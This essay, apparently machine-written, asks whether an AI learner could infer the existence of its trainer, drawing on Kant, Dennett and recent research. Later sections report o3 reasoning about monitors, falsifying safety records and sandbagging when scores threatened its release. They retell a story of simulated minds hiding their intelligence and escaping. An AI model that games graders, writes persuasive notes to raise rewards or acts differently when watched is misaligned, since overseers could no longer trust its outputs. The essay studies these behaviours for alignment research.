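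The example learner may never perceive its trainer, but Kant doesn't require it to. Elsewhere in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he allows us to infer an invisible magnetic matter from the movements of iron filings, because natural laws connect the two. Ordinary causes connect a trainer with its puzzles in the same way.

Swinburne thinks the objection fails even for God, because Kant and Hume were wrong about the limits of human understanding. *Modern Criticisms to Natural Theology and Swinburne’s Probabilistic Approach* (Portugal, 2021) considers their criticisms alongside Swinburne's method, which aims at probability. Kant was attacking a claim to complete certainty, so part of his criticism does not apply to Swinburne's argument. The question remains why the architect should be unlimited, and Swinburne answers that unlimited power is simpler.

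### Trees and watches

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant imagines someone who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. The finder would attribute it to a being with reason, because the chance of the sea, the wind or passing animals drawing such a figure seems very small. Kant accepts this inference, but he thinks living things are a different case.

Kant calls a living thing a natural end, or natural purpose, because it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree fits this description in three ways. It produces other trees of its own kind. It grows by turning what it takes in into its own material. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree produces its leaves but dies if it repeatedly loses them.

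A natural end has to meet two conditions. Its parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, which is also true of a watch, where each wheel is there for the sake of the others. The parts must also produce one another, and a watch doesn't meet this condition because one wheel moves another but doesn't make it. A watch can't replace a missing part, repair itself or produce more watches, so we have to look outside it for its maker.

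Paley later imagined a watch that could make watches, and thought it would be even better evidence of a maker. Kant held nearly the opposite view, that we say "far too little" about nature when we compare it with art, because the comparison suggests a craftsman outside the organism, whereas organisms organise themselves. He doesn't conclude that matter can organise itself unaided. Strictly speaking, he says, the organisation of living things is unlike any kind of causation we know, so a comparison with our own purposes can only be a distant guide.

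### A rule for investigators

Kant calls a principle constitutive if it describes what things are like, and regulative if it guides how we investigate them. Suppose a proofreader reads every page as if it contained a mistake. This regulative rule is useful even when many pages turn out to be clean, in which case the constitutive claim that every page contains a mistake is false. The proofreader can follow the rule without believing the claim, and the rule's usefulness is no evidence that the claim is true.

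Kant says anatomists have to assume that nothing in a plant or animal is in vain. According to the chemist Robert Boyle, William Harvey discovered the circulation of the blood by asking why veins have valves that let blood flow only one way. Harvey could have asked this without any view about who, if anyone, had put the valves there.

Kant separates two claims. The first is that only a cause acting on purpose could have produced a given creature. The second is that minds like ours can understand how the creature is possible only by thinking of such a cause. Kant thinks we are entitled to the second claim, which is about us, but that nobody can check whether a supreme intelligence stands behind nature.

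Kant also warns against arguing in a circle. If biologists use God to explain why organs suit their uses, and theologians then cite those organs to prove that God exists, neither has supported the other. He recommends speaking of nature's wisdom or economy, as if matter had intentions. Everybody knows that matter can't have intentions, so nobody will mistake the phrase for theology. The *Critique of Pure Reason* compares ideas used in this way to reflections in a mirror. The objects seem to lie behind the glass, and this illusion helps us see what is behind our backs, as long as we don't look for the objects behind the mirror.

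### Mechanism, purpose and a blade of grass

Biologists also look for physical causes, and this seems to conflict with explaining organs by their purposes. Kant calls the conflict the antinomy of teleological judgement, an antinomy being a pair of principles that both seem justified but contradict each other:

| | As a rule for investigators | As a claim about things |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Look for a mechanical explanation of every material thing | Mechanical laws alone can produce every material thing |
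| Purpose | Think of some material things in terms of purposes, since mechanical laws alone don't let us understand them | Mechanical laws alone cannot produce some material things |

The two claims can't both be true, and Kant thinks we can't prove either, but we can follow both rules at once. A biologist, for example, can trace the chemistry of a heartbeat as far as it goes and still ask what the heart is for.

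In *Critique of Judgment* §§75-77, Kant calls it absurd to hope for "another Newton" who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had arranged. But he also thinks it presumptuous to say that nature contains no such explanation. He argues that human minds start from general concepts, which leave the details of particular things open, so the fit between an organism's parts looks to us like a coincidence that needs a purpose to explain it. A different kind of mind, which grasped particular things directly, might see how mechanism produced them. He adds that probabilities are irrelevant here. That is hard to accept, since someone who can't prove whether such an explanation exists may still have reason to think one answer more likely.

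The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* describes a long disagreement about what Kant means by "mechanical". If he means causation in general, he contradicts the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where the principle that every event has a cause is constitutive. Peter McLaughlin and Henry Allison think he means explaining a whole by its parts, and say that organisms can't be explained this way because their parts depend on the whole. Hannah Ginsborg thinks he means explaining a thing by the powers of the matter it came from. She points out that clocks need to be explained by purposes as much as organisms do, even though a clock's parts don't produce one another.

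Scholars also ask whether the idea of a natural end makes sense, since it requires us to think of one thing as both designed and not designed. Ginsborg answers that we can hold things to a standard without supposing that anyone designed them to meet it. For example, a heart that can't pump is defective whether or not anyone meant it to pump. Similarly, the example learner could call a puzzle with a missing atom defective before deciding whether puzzles have an author. Andrea Gambarotto thinks Kant's position is unstable because Kant never separated the idea of purpose from that of intention. According to PhilPapers, Hegel went further than Kant and argued that we can know there are real purposes in nature.

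### What is it all for?

Thinking of organs as having purposes doesn't tell us why there are any organisms. Kant considers the people of the far north, who have reindeer to pull their sleighs, sea animals for food and fuel, and driftwood that currents bring from warmer lands. These things seem to have been arranged for them, but that doesn't explain why anyone has to live there. Similarly, grass feeds oxen and oxen feed people, but this doesn't tell us why there should be people.

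A final purpose is one that needs no further purpose to justify it. In section 85 of the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant argues that we can never find one through physico-theology, because everything we observe in nature is useful only for something else. Without a final purpose, we could infer at most a skilled intelligence behind separate contrivances, not a wise one. We couldn't even tell whether it had a plan for the whole or produced things by the necessity of its nature, as animals build by instinct. Kant thinks only morality supplies a final purpose, because human beings, as moral agents, have a worth that doesn't depend on their being useful for anything.

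The example learner would face a similar series of questions. It might work out that easy puzzles prepare it for hard ones, and that hard ones teach it to find molecules that fit proteins, but still not know why anyone would want such molecules. Its difficulty is less deep than Kant's because the trainer's reasons end in ordinary wants, such as curing a disease, so it could find the answer by learning a few more facts.

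### The Newton who came

Darwin published the *Origin* sixty-nine years after Kant's remark about the blade of grass. Kant had already considered part of the idea. He noticed that many animals share a basic skeleton, with some parts lengthened and others shortened, and thought this a reason to suspect a common parent. An "archaeologist of nature" might even trace them back to the earth itself, which first gave birth to less well-adapted creatures, which then gave birth to better-adapted ones. But Kant said that the earth would then need an organisation already suited to producing them all, so this would only push the explanation further back. When a new trait became hereditary, he took it to be a useful capacity that the species had possessed from the start.

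Darwin's theory doesn't need any such store of capacities, because selection can build adaptations out of variations that arose for no purpose. So Kant was wrong about what human beings could explain. At most, a defender could say that his claim still holds for the first living things, because selection needs something that already reproduces. But the first reproducers could have been far simpler than grass, and Kant's confidence rested partly on the belief, common in his day, that organisms consist of a special living matter. Biologists have since abandoned that belief.

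Kant's rule for investigators has lasted better. Biologists still say that hearts are for pumping, and several philosophers have used Kant to explain how this can be true without a designer, but John Zammito has argued forcefully that Kant is no help with the modern debate. Since 1790, we have learned why the rule works. Asking what an organ does for its owner usually gets an answer because useful organs were the ones that spread.

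### Dennett's design stance

Daniel Dennett built a general theory out of this kind of reasoning. From what he calls the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. For example, we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we go further and treat the thing as having beliefs and goals.

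Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, applies the method to a mysterious set of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient Greek shipwreck near the island of Antikythera. The device was almost certainly a model of the heavens. Dennett's evidence is that it would have been a good one, since its wheels would have turned at rates that match what the Greeks knew about the planets. Likewise, if an object would have pitted cherries badly, that is evidence against calling it a cherry-pitter.

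Biologists who ask why a bird lays four eggs also start by assuming there is a good reason. They work out what would have to be true for three to be too few and five too many, and check. If the prediction fails, they look for something they have left out. They assume good design because they couldn't interpret anything otherwise, but Dennett says they don't have to believe that evolution makes everything for the best.

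Dennett's view so far resembles Kant's, but the two disagree about why the assumption is legitimate. Kant thinks human minds can't do without it and refuses to say what in nature corresponds to it. Dennett thinks it is a strategy that works because natural selection really did favour eyes because they see. Some philosophers object that Dennett has to treat selection itself as if it had reasons, which would bring back Kant's "as if". Dennett does talk of consulting "Mother Nature", but we can usually restate her reasons as facts about which birds left more offspring, and in those cases the talk is only a convenience.

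Dennett also denies that an inventor's intentions settle what an invention is for. An obsolete mainframe computer makes a good anchor for a large boat, whatever its builders intended. The example learner should likewise not assume that its puzzles are for whatever their makers intended. If the puzzles come from an old chemistry database, they may now serve to teach it about shape, although the chemists compiled them for something else. The learner could therefore get one answer by asking what a puzzle does, without imagining a designer, and another by asking what a designer would have wanted.

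### Acting as if there were a trainer

Suppose the learner notices that its scores look as if someone preferred molecules that are easy to manufacture. It predicts its rewards as if someone had this preference, but holds no opinion about whether anyone does. It then has to choose between two molecules, A and B. A fits the protein better by all the chemistry it knows, but its as-if model predicts a reward of 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, so it proposes B.

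A second learner that firmly believes in a trainer and makes the same predictions would also propose B. Both learners choose the answer with the highest expected reward, so believing that there is a person behind the rewards makes no difference if the expected rewards are the same. An auditor who looked inside the first learner for a belief about people would find none, even though its answers would suit the scorer as well as the second learner's do.

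The learner may not even need an as-if model. The language models that learned to follow other people's wrong hints could have done so from their rewards alone.

Kant would not have been surprised that the two learners agree. He says his rule is satisfactory for every theoretical and practical use of human reason, and asks what we lose if we can't prove anything stronger. Those who want to keep AI systems ignorant of people hope that a system with only this rule would lack something important.

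Something is lost when a situation is new. Suppose the learner could add a persuasive note to an answer. The note would raise the reward by 0.20 if someone reads it, and lower it by 0.05 if only a program does. If p is the probability of a reader, the expected gain is

0.20p − 0.05(1 − p) = 0.25p − 0.05

This is positive when p is above 0.2, so a learner that believes in a trainer who reads its answers has a reason to write the note at the first opportunity. A learner that uses its as-if model only to predict scores for molecules has no such reason. But if it adds a note by accident and the score goes up, it can include notes in its model and keep writing them, still without believing that anyone reads them. So where there is feedback, ignorance of the trainer may only delay the behaviour.

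A learner's lack of belief in a trainer would be a more useful safeguard against behaviour that the learner can't practise, such as preparing for a single, unscored inspection after training. The record of rewards contains nothing about inspections. A learner that believed in a trainer could reason that anyone who had gone to so much trouble would probably check the result, and could prepare for the check. A learner that only treated its rewards as if someone had chosen them would have to ask what this imagined chooser would do next, and then act on the answer. Only its own restraint in using the as-if model would prevent it from doing so.

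That restraint also has less support here than in Kant's case. He thought no experience could settle whether nature has an intelligent cause, but experience can reveal a trainer, so the learner is more like the finder of the hexagon. A stream of puzzles, unlike a tree, doesn't grow or repair itself. Suppose the as-if model gave a probability of 0.8 to each of the last 20 results, and the best rival gave 0.5. The evidence then favours the as-if model by (0.8/0.5)^20, or about 12,000 to one.

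This is strong evidence that the scores follow a preference for molecules that are easy to make. But a program that calculated the cost of each molecule would produce the same scores, so the learner would be right to stay undecided about whether anyone holds the preference, though it would still propose B.

A trainer who relies on the learner's ignorance should therefore test its choices as well as its beliefs. For example, the trainer could ask for the best-fitting molecule in puzzles where that molecule is expensive to make, and see whether the learner proposes a cheaper one that it has reason to think fits worse.

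## What evidence does a learner have that natural theologians lacked?

A trainer can test a learner's choices, but a learner can also run small tests on its trainer, by changing its answers and watching the rewards. Nobody who argues from nature to God can do much of this. In other ways the learner may be worse off:

| | Natural theologian | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Things to observe | One universe | Many tasks, often from one source |
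| Experiments | Can't vary the laws of nature | Can vary its answers and see how rewards respond |
| Writing by the maker | Sets revelation aside | May receive instructions, file headers or error messages |
| Other minds | Knows plenty | May know none |
| Memory | Has books and colleagues | May keep nothing from one task to the next |
| What it has learned | Can usually state it | May act on it without being able to state it |

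A learner sees many tasks, which weakens Hume's objection that we have only one universe to reason from. If the example learner suspects that its trainer favours molecules with rings, it can check this against the next thousand puzzles. But even ten thousand puzzles come from only one trainer, and the learner has never seen another supply of puzzles begin, with or without a trainer. It can therefore learn a great deal about the patterns in its own puzzles but very little about where such supplies come from.

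Being able to act is a bigger advantage. The learner can test whether its failures affect which puzzles it gets. Before each of 20 batches, it picks ring puzzles or chain puzzles at random and deliberately fails that kind. If nothing is responding, the next batch should contain more of the failed kind about half the time, and the probability of this happening all 20 times is about 1 in a million. If it does happen all 20 times, no hidden cause could explain both the failures and the batches, because the learner chose at random. Something must be responding to its answers, though it could be a program.

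These experiments have a cost. Deliberate failures score badly, so training would tend to make the learner lose the habit of experimenting.

Prayer is the closest theological equivalent to submitting an answer and receiving a score. In 1872 Francis Galton pointed out that members of royal houses died younger on average than clergymen, lawyers or gentry, although congregations regularly prayed for their monarchs to live long. Believers could reply that God has no obligation to take part in experiments, whereas a scoring program scores every answer a learner submits.

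A trainer may also leave written evidence. Many language models receive instructions that name the company that made them. The example learner gets no such instructions, but it could learn more from one readable file header than from a thousand puzzles, even if the header described someone who made the file years earlier.

We have assumed that the example learner keeps a record, but many learners don't. Without one, a learner couldn't notice that its puzzles had arrived in order of difficulty, or that the same molecule had scored 0.9 one day and 0.2 another. Training would still change its weights, so it might come to propose molecules with rings without any record of a ring earning a reward. To use this habit as evidence about its trainer, it would have to notice the habit and reason about it.

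### Facts that no training item states

Language models can sometimes state what training has stored in them. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337", which was Paris. None of the training items named Paris, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from it. One distance only puts a place somewhere on a circle, and it usually takes three to locate it. The researchers then asked the model which cities the numbers stood for, without showing it any distances, and it named the right city 56% of the time.

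In another task, each training item gave the result of a coin flip. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers used the trained models' probabilities to identify which coin each model had seen, and were right for 22 of 24 models. Models did worse when they were given up to 200 of the training items in their prompt but no extra training, so the trained models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training.

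The results were unreliable, especially when the hidden fact had no label like "City 50337". In 2024 Treutlein and colleagues thought models were unlikely to infer hidden facts in situations that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now several generations old.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options. The model could then report those weights accurately without looking at its choices, and it got better at this with practice. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, and it began to behave in other ways as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

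Scattered evidence also matters when models learn grammar. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) set aside the sentences that showed the pattern directly and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For every pattern, retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without a matched random group. So someone who wanted to keep a model ignorant of people would have to remove more than the sentences about people.

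These models had a large advantage over the example learner because they already knew a lot about the world. GPT-3.5 could say that City 50337 was Paris only because it had read about Paris. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) distinguishes finding a pattern in observations from explaining them with facts from earlier training. A model that had never heard of cities could still have worked out where the place was, much as a learner can predict its rewards without believing in a trainer. But a design argument requires explaining the observations, and the example learner has no facts about trainers to explain them with.

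### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Yudkowsky, is about people who do have to think of the explanation for themselves. In its world, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to change brightness, one every 1,005 milliseconds, each by a factor of exactly 256. The changes are evenly spaced only when seen from Earth, so they seem to be aimed at it.

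Most people take the sequence of bright and dim for a binary message. More careful thinkers agree that something like intelligence probably produced it, but suggest that the source might be an evolutionary process among things that can make stars flicker. They also point out that anyone this powerful could have signalled more simply with a bright light.

The bits fall into groups of 32, and neighbouring groups are similar. After 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, the sequence almost repeats itself, as if a second row of a picture had begun. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 256 rows. By then people have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

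Two theories remain after years of study. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it describes a cellular automaton, a system like Conway's Game of Life. Bright students who have never seen the message study the first 32 rows and try to predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data they came from.

Ten years later, a second grid arrives. After 128 bits, people can tell that the objects in the five-dimensional space have moved slightly and that the leading automaton theories are wrong. The third grid, after another ten years, adds information about acceleration and forces a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. By then they have worked out a good deal of another universe's physics from a few pictures.

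People take far longer to learn about the senders. They realise only after millennia that some of the objects are creatures with tentacles, trying to teach them to say "rock". The senders have badly underestimated them, which suggests that the senders are not very bright. People also become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. They hide their intelligence, persuade the senders to give them internet access, and pay one of them to mix the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines. This takes half a billion years on Earth but three days for the senders, who never suspect anything.

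The story is a warning about AI in which people on Earth stand for the AI and the senders stand for us. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. He says a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame.

### Information and the means to extract it

This moral combines a claim about how much information data contain with a claim about how much a reasoner could get out of them. Information theory supports the claim about data. If T is what we want to know and X is the data, then X tells us on average

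I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X)

bits about T. H(T) is our uncertainty before we see the data, and H(T | X) is our average uncertainty afterwards. The result can't be more than the number of bits in X, but this is a generous limit. Choosing between 1,000 equally probable kinds of trainer takes about 10 bits, and a single puzzle may contain thousands. The more important restriction, which Yudkowsky also mentions, is that the data must be correlated with what we want to know. Otherwise I(T; X) is zero, however many puzzles there are.

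The claim about reasoners needs different support. To find the upper limit, Yudkowsky imagines using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and look for those where stars flicker in the observed order. A finite reasoner trying every program of just 100 bits at a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Scientists find theories much faster because they have good ideas about where to look, but we can't infer from a limit on information how good those ideas can get.

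*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a 2023 reply by the computational physicist who writes as titotal, argues that extra frames of video soon stop adding much, since frame 21 shows little that the first 20 did not. A webcam also can't isolate the relevant forces. By Newton's formula, two small apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and even a very slight draught would hide this. Simpler theories would explain the fall just as well, such as that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To get Newton's explanation, the reasoner would have to suppose there was an enormous unseen mass below the picture.

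titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics made without Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's. A learner could make a similar mistake by taking features of the program that generates its puzzles for laws of chemistry.

This is a strong case that a few frames could not justify believing in general relativity. But Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would be considering the theory, perhaps ranked below Newton's. titotal answers that what matters is whether the reasoner could achieve anything with knowledge from the frames. That seems right for a reasoner that can only watch. But a learner that can act may benefit even from a poorly supported idea, such as the idea that it has a trainer, because the idea could suggest an experiment.

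When Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animation in 2024, one reader objected that the people in it have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI has only what its makers provide. The same reader thought it absurd to infer how five-dimensional creatures reproduce from a video of them touching a rock, because far too many kinds of creature could touch rocks. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to a learner that tries to infer its trainer's nature from good puzzles.

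Compression would also have made the message much harder to read. People in the story find the grid because its second row nearly repeats the first, and a good compressor removes that kind of repetition. The picture would have fitted into fewer bits, but those bits would have looked almost random to anyone who didn't know the compression method.

*Alien Message Contest Solution* describes a 2022 contest to decode an invented message. A simple rule generated the file: take numbers x and y from the front of a queue and write xy + 1, x − y and y − x at the back. Contestants had two weeks but decoded it in two days. The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but regretted storing the numbers in a standard format that human programmers already knew.

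Heller (2018), in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media*, reports a larger trial. The message had 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757, so a solver who found these prime factors could arrange it as seven pages of pictures and numbers. It avoided human units by giving lengths and times as multiples of quantities built from constants of nature. Heller received 66 correct solutions, about half of them fully independent. Most came from western Europe and the east coast of North America, perhaps partly because the challenge was in English. Heller acknowledges that nobody can run a truly blind test on Earth, because no two civilisations here have developed astronomy independently. The solvers also had an advantage over the example learner, because they all knew what a picture was and that someone had sent one.

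### Traces in the puzzles

The example learner's data contain no text about people, but people's habits could still have left traces in them:

| Trace | What it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers use ten digits | Makers who count in tens, perhaps on their fingers | A convention that machines have inherited |
| The unit of distance matches no atom or bond | Makers who also measure other things | An arbitrary choice by a program |
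| Every line of a file has 80 characters | Equipment with room for 80 | A format that has outlived the equipment |
| Measurements often end in 0 or 5 | People reading instruments by eye | A mixture of rounded and unrounded data |
| The proteins come mostly from a few species | Makers who want medicines for those species | A database of whatever was easiest to study |
| Rewards drop suddenly at round numbers | A rule that somebody wrote | A physical limit that happens to fall there |

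The number base is weak evidence about the trainer's body, since the Babylonians had ten fingers but counted in base 60. The file format could mislead the learner about when its trainer lived. For decades the Protein Data Bank, the main public collection of protein structures, used lines of 80 characters because punched cards had 80 columns. A learner could correctly infer that the format was designed for a machine with 80 columns, but its trainer may never have seen a punched card.

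Data can contain information that a reasoner can't extract. For example, a typical single bond between two carbon atoms is 1.54 ångströms long. An ångström is one ten-billionth of a metre, and the metre was originally defined as one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. The number 1.54 therefore depends on the size of the Earth, but the learner could not work out the Earth's size from it without knowing how people had defined the metre.

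The learner may be able to infer more from rounding. Suppose that 30 of 40 measurements end in 0 or 5. If all ten final digits were equally likely, the probability of at least 30 would be about 1 in 9 trillion. If a program had rounded everything to the nearest 5, all 40 would end in 0 or 5. We would expect exceptions like the other ten from people, who favour 0 and 5 when they read a scale by eye but don't always use them. The exceptions could also come from a second source that doesn't round, so the learner should check whether they occur together.

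The learner could test whether the proteins were chosen for a medical purpose by proposing molecules that fit both the target protein and other proteins from the same species. A trainer who wanted medicines might give these molecules a lower score because of possible side effects. If the proteins were chosen only because they were the easiest to study, the trainer would have no particular reason to lower the score.

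The learner could also look for thresholds by proposing molecules just above and just below a suspected limit. In 1997 Christopher Lipinski and his colleagues published a rule for predicting which swallowed drugs the body will absorb poorly. The warning signs are a molecular mass above 500, a score above 5 on a scale of how readily the drug dissolves in fat, more than 5 hydrogen-bond donors, and more than 10 hydrogen-bond acceptors. If nature had set the limits, and each was equally likely to fall at any whole number, the probability that all four would be multiples of five is (1/5)^4, or 1 in 625. If rewards dropped at these limits, the learner would have some evidence that somebody had rounded them. It might also infer from its knowledge of chemistry that the molecules had to pass through something fatty, like a cell membrane, which would be a clue to their purpose. But Lipinski's group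 did the rounding, and the trainer may have copied the rule without thinking about it.

The learner shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios for all these traces as if they were independent, which was Roy Meadow's mistake about cot deaths. One old chemistry database could have supplied the digits, units, line length and rounding. The traces would then be good evidence of a single group of people, who may have had nothing to do with the learner's training. The rewards are better evidence about the trainer, because a chemistry database doesn't score answers.

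### Models trained on old text

A more direct experiment would be to train a capable model on text that never mentions AI and see whether it worked out what it was. No published experiment of this kind has come to light, but several groups have trained models only on old text. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes a workshop on such models in Zurich. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training data stop at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946, according to daily.dev. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes making a small model with data up to 1900 for about 80 dollars.

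*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a language model trained on English text from before 1931. In April 2026 it was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of. They filtered out later material, but some got through, so the model has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Talkie also picked up modern influences through its rewards. To teach it to follow instructions, Levine and colleagues had a current AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in lists, like an article on a modern website. The example learner's rewards could similarly carry information that its trainer had kept out of the puzzles.

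Talkie's training text contains another trace of modern machines. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so programs had to turn scanned pages into text, and they made many mistakes. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "the people" became "^he people". A reader in 1930 might have blamed the printer for one such mistake, but a reader who found the same kinds of mistake in thousands of books from different publishers could infer that all of them had been through a similar copying process, and that a person probably didn't do the copying.

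There is no sign that talkie has drawn such a conclusion. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes a social media comment by David Duvenaud that, as far as talkie's makers can tell, the models are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cut-off date by introspection. No published test supports the comment.

*Who does Talkie say it is?*, an online collection by Breen, shows how the model talkie answers "Who are you?" when Breen makes individual neurons, the small units that make up its network, more or less active than usual. The answers include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. They tell us little about what talkie would infer from evidence, because they come from an altered model and an AI system picked some of them for being surprising.

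Even if a test on talkie succeeded, we would learn only part of what we want to know about the example learner. Talkie's training text has nothing about modern computers, but it includes a great deal about people and probably about imaginary machines that think. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", appeared in English in 1923. If talkie generated the claim that somebody had built it, it might be repeating a story.

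Researchers could check this by showing the model a true record of its training tasks and rewards on some occasions and a scrambled copy on others, then comparing how often it concludes that somebody was training it. If the rates are the same, the order of events in the record made no difference. If the rate is higher with the true record, the model is using at least some of the evidence.

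## Do current AI models infer their trainers correctly?

The proposed test would use talkie, a model that has read nothing about modern AI. Most current models have read a great deal about it, including research papers on how companies train and test models. If one of these models concludes that something is grading it, it may be applying what it has read rather than inferring a trainer from the order in its tasks.

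Natural theologians set revelation aside, but nobody can make current models set aside what they have read about trainers. This is the main limit on what we can learn from these models about design arguments. Suppose reading has made a model 99.9% sure that systems like it have trainers. A stream of tasks a thousand times as probable with a trainer as without one would raise its odds from 999:1 to 999,000:1. But the model would have given the right answer before it saw any tasks, so its being right doesn't show whether the tasks alone could have justified that answer.

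Researchers can still find out how models use the idea of a trainer and how often they get the details wrong.

### What counts as metagaming?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, a stage that aimed to make it more capable and came before any safety training. They studied its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers.

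In tabletop games, a player is metagaming if they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what their character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. For example, in a task to repair a program, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would check the repair.

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers thinking about feedback even when the model hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even when it is wrong about how the feedback works. It excludes thinking about feedback that the task itself fully explains. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed this breadth because o3's reasoning had become so tangled by the end of this stage that they often couldn't tell whether o3 thought it was in a test. In one task, o3 referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training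 environment".

An automated grader read the chains of thought and marked those that contained metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also used a narrower measure of how often the model recognised an alignment test, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Critics have objected that what lies "outside the story" depends on what the writer had in mind. Suppose two chemists give the example learner the same puzzle. One thinks of the scoring as a separate matter, while the other expects the learner to consider it, because the scoring defines what a good fit is. The same thought would then be metagaming in one case and not in the other. To find out which case it was in, the learner would have to ask who wrote the puzzle and why, and that question is itself outside the story.

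The critics' best example is a transcript in which o3 had to say whether a passage was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". Its answer was wrong according to the answer key, but it had spent much of its reasoning trying to work out what the phrase meant and where the question came from. The phrase is vague, since people other than a model's developers also test it. It is also hard to see how o3 could have answered without thinking about who would send such a question. Its wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that it had a wrong belief about its trainers.

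The objection is weaker in the clearer cases. In one, the model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, then reasoned that somebody might be monitoring the conversation and would see. Whatever the writer intended, the model had inferred an observer that the task didn't mention. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, so their figures measure how often the model reasons this way, not how often it misbehaves.

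### Does the model recognise that something is grading it?

A model that already believes in trainers still has to work out whether a particular task has a grader. During the stage of training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, which included no alignment tests, the share of samples from alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal tests of engineering skill, where that would have been false, so o3 hadn't simply started to write it everywhere. Metagaming in the broad sense increased on both kinds of test.

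Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. In a task where the model could falsify safety records, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also developed its own vocabulary, increasingly using words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to something outside the task that observed or scored it. The researchers found these words only by reading many transcripts, and a search for obvious terms like "test" would have missed some of the reasoning.

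It is less clear that o3 got better at recognizing tests. According to a footnote in the version OpenAI published, o3 did not get significantly better over the same period at distinguishing tests from real use when asked afterwards. Training may only have made it more likely to raise the question of whether it was being tested.

The stakes also affected how often the model mentioned being tested. In one version of a test, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would prevent its release. In another, scoring below the threshold would prevent it. The model was told in both versions that it was in a test, but remarks about being tested became significantly more common during training only in the first, where it had a reason to do badly. So a model with the same evidence of a test in two cases may mention it more in one because being tested affects what it should do there.

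OpenAI then gave o3 further training, including training for safety, before releasing it. This changed the rate of metagaming very differently from one test to another:

| Test | End of the capability stage | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task, where the model might falsely claim success | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score would have unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |
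| Records that the model could falsify to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the test with falsifiable records, bad behaviour fell along with metagaming, from 95.2% of samples to 0.7%. In the test that gave the model a reason to do badly, bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model stopped falsifying records for the reasons its developers intended or just stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

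Models can think about a grader without writing those thoughts down. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Counts of such thoughts based on the chain of thought may therefore be too low.

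The evidence about o3 also comes from a small sample of situations. Most of the detailed results concern five tests. OpenAI says the researchers first picked these tests for technical reasons and had no principled reason to average them together. The researchers studied only one model in depth, though they saw the same increase in more recent training runs.

### Telling tests from real use

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models how likely it was that each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test. The material came from 61 datasets, some of them records of real use. Given a random test and a random piece of real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both the model and people did better on transcripts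 of a model carrying out a task with tools than on ordinary chats.

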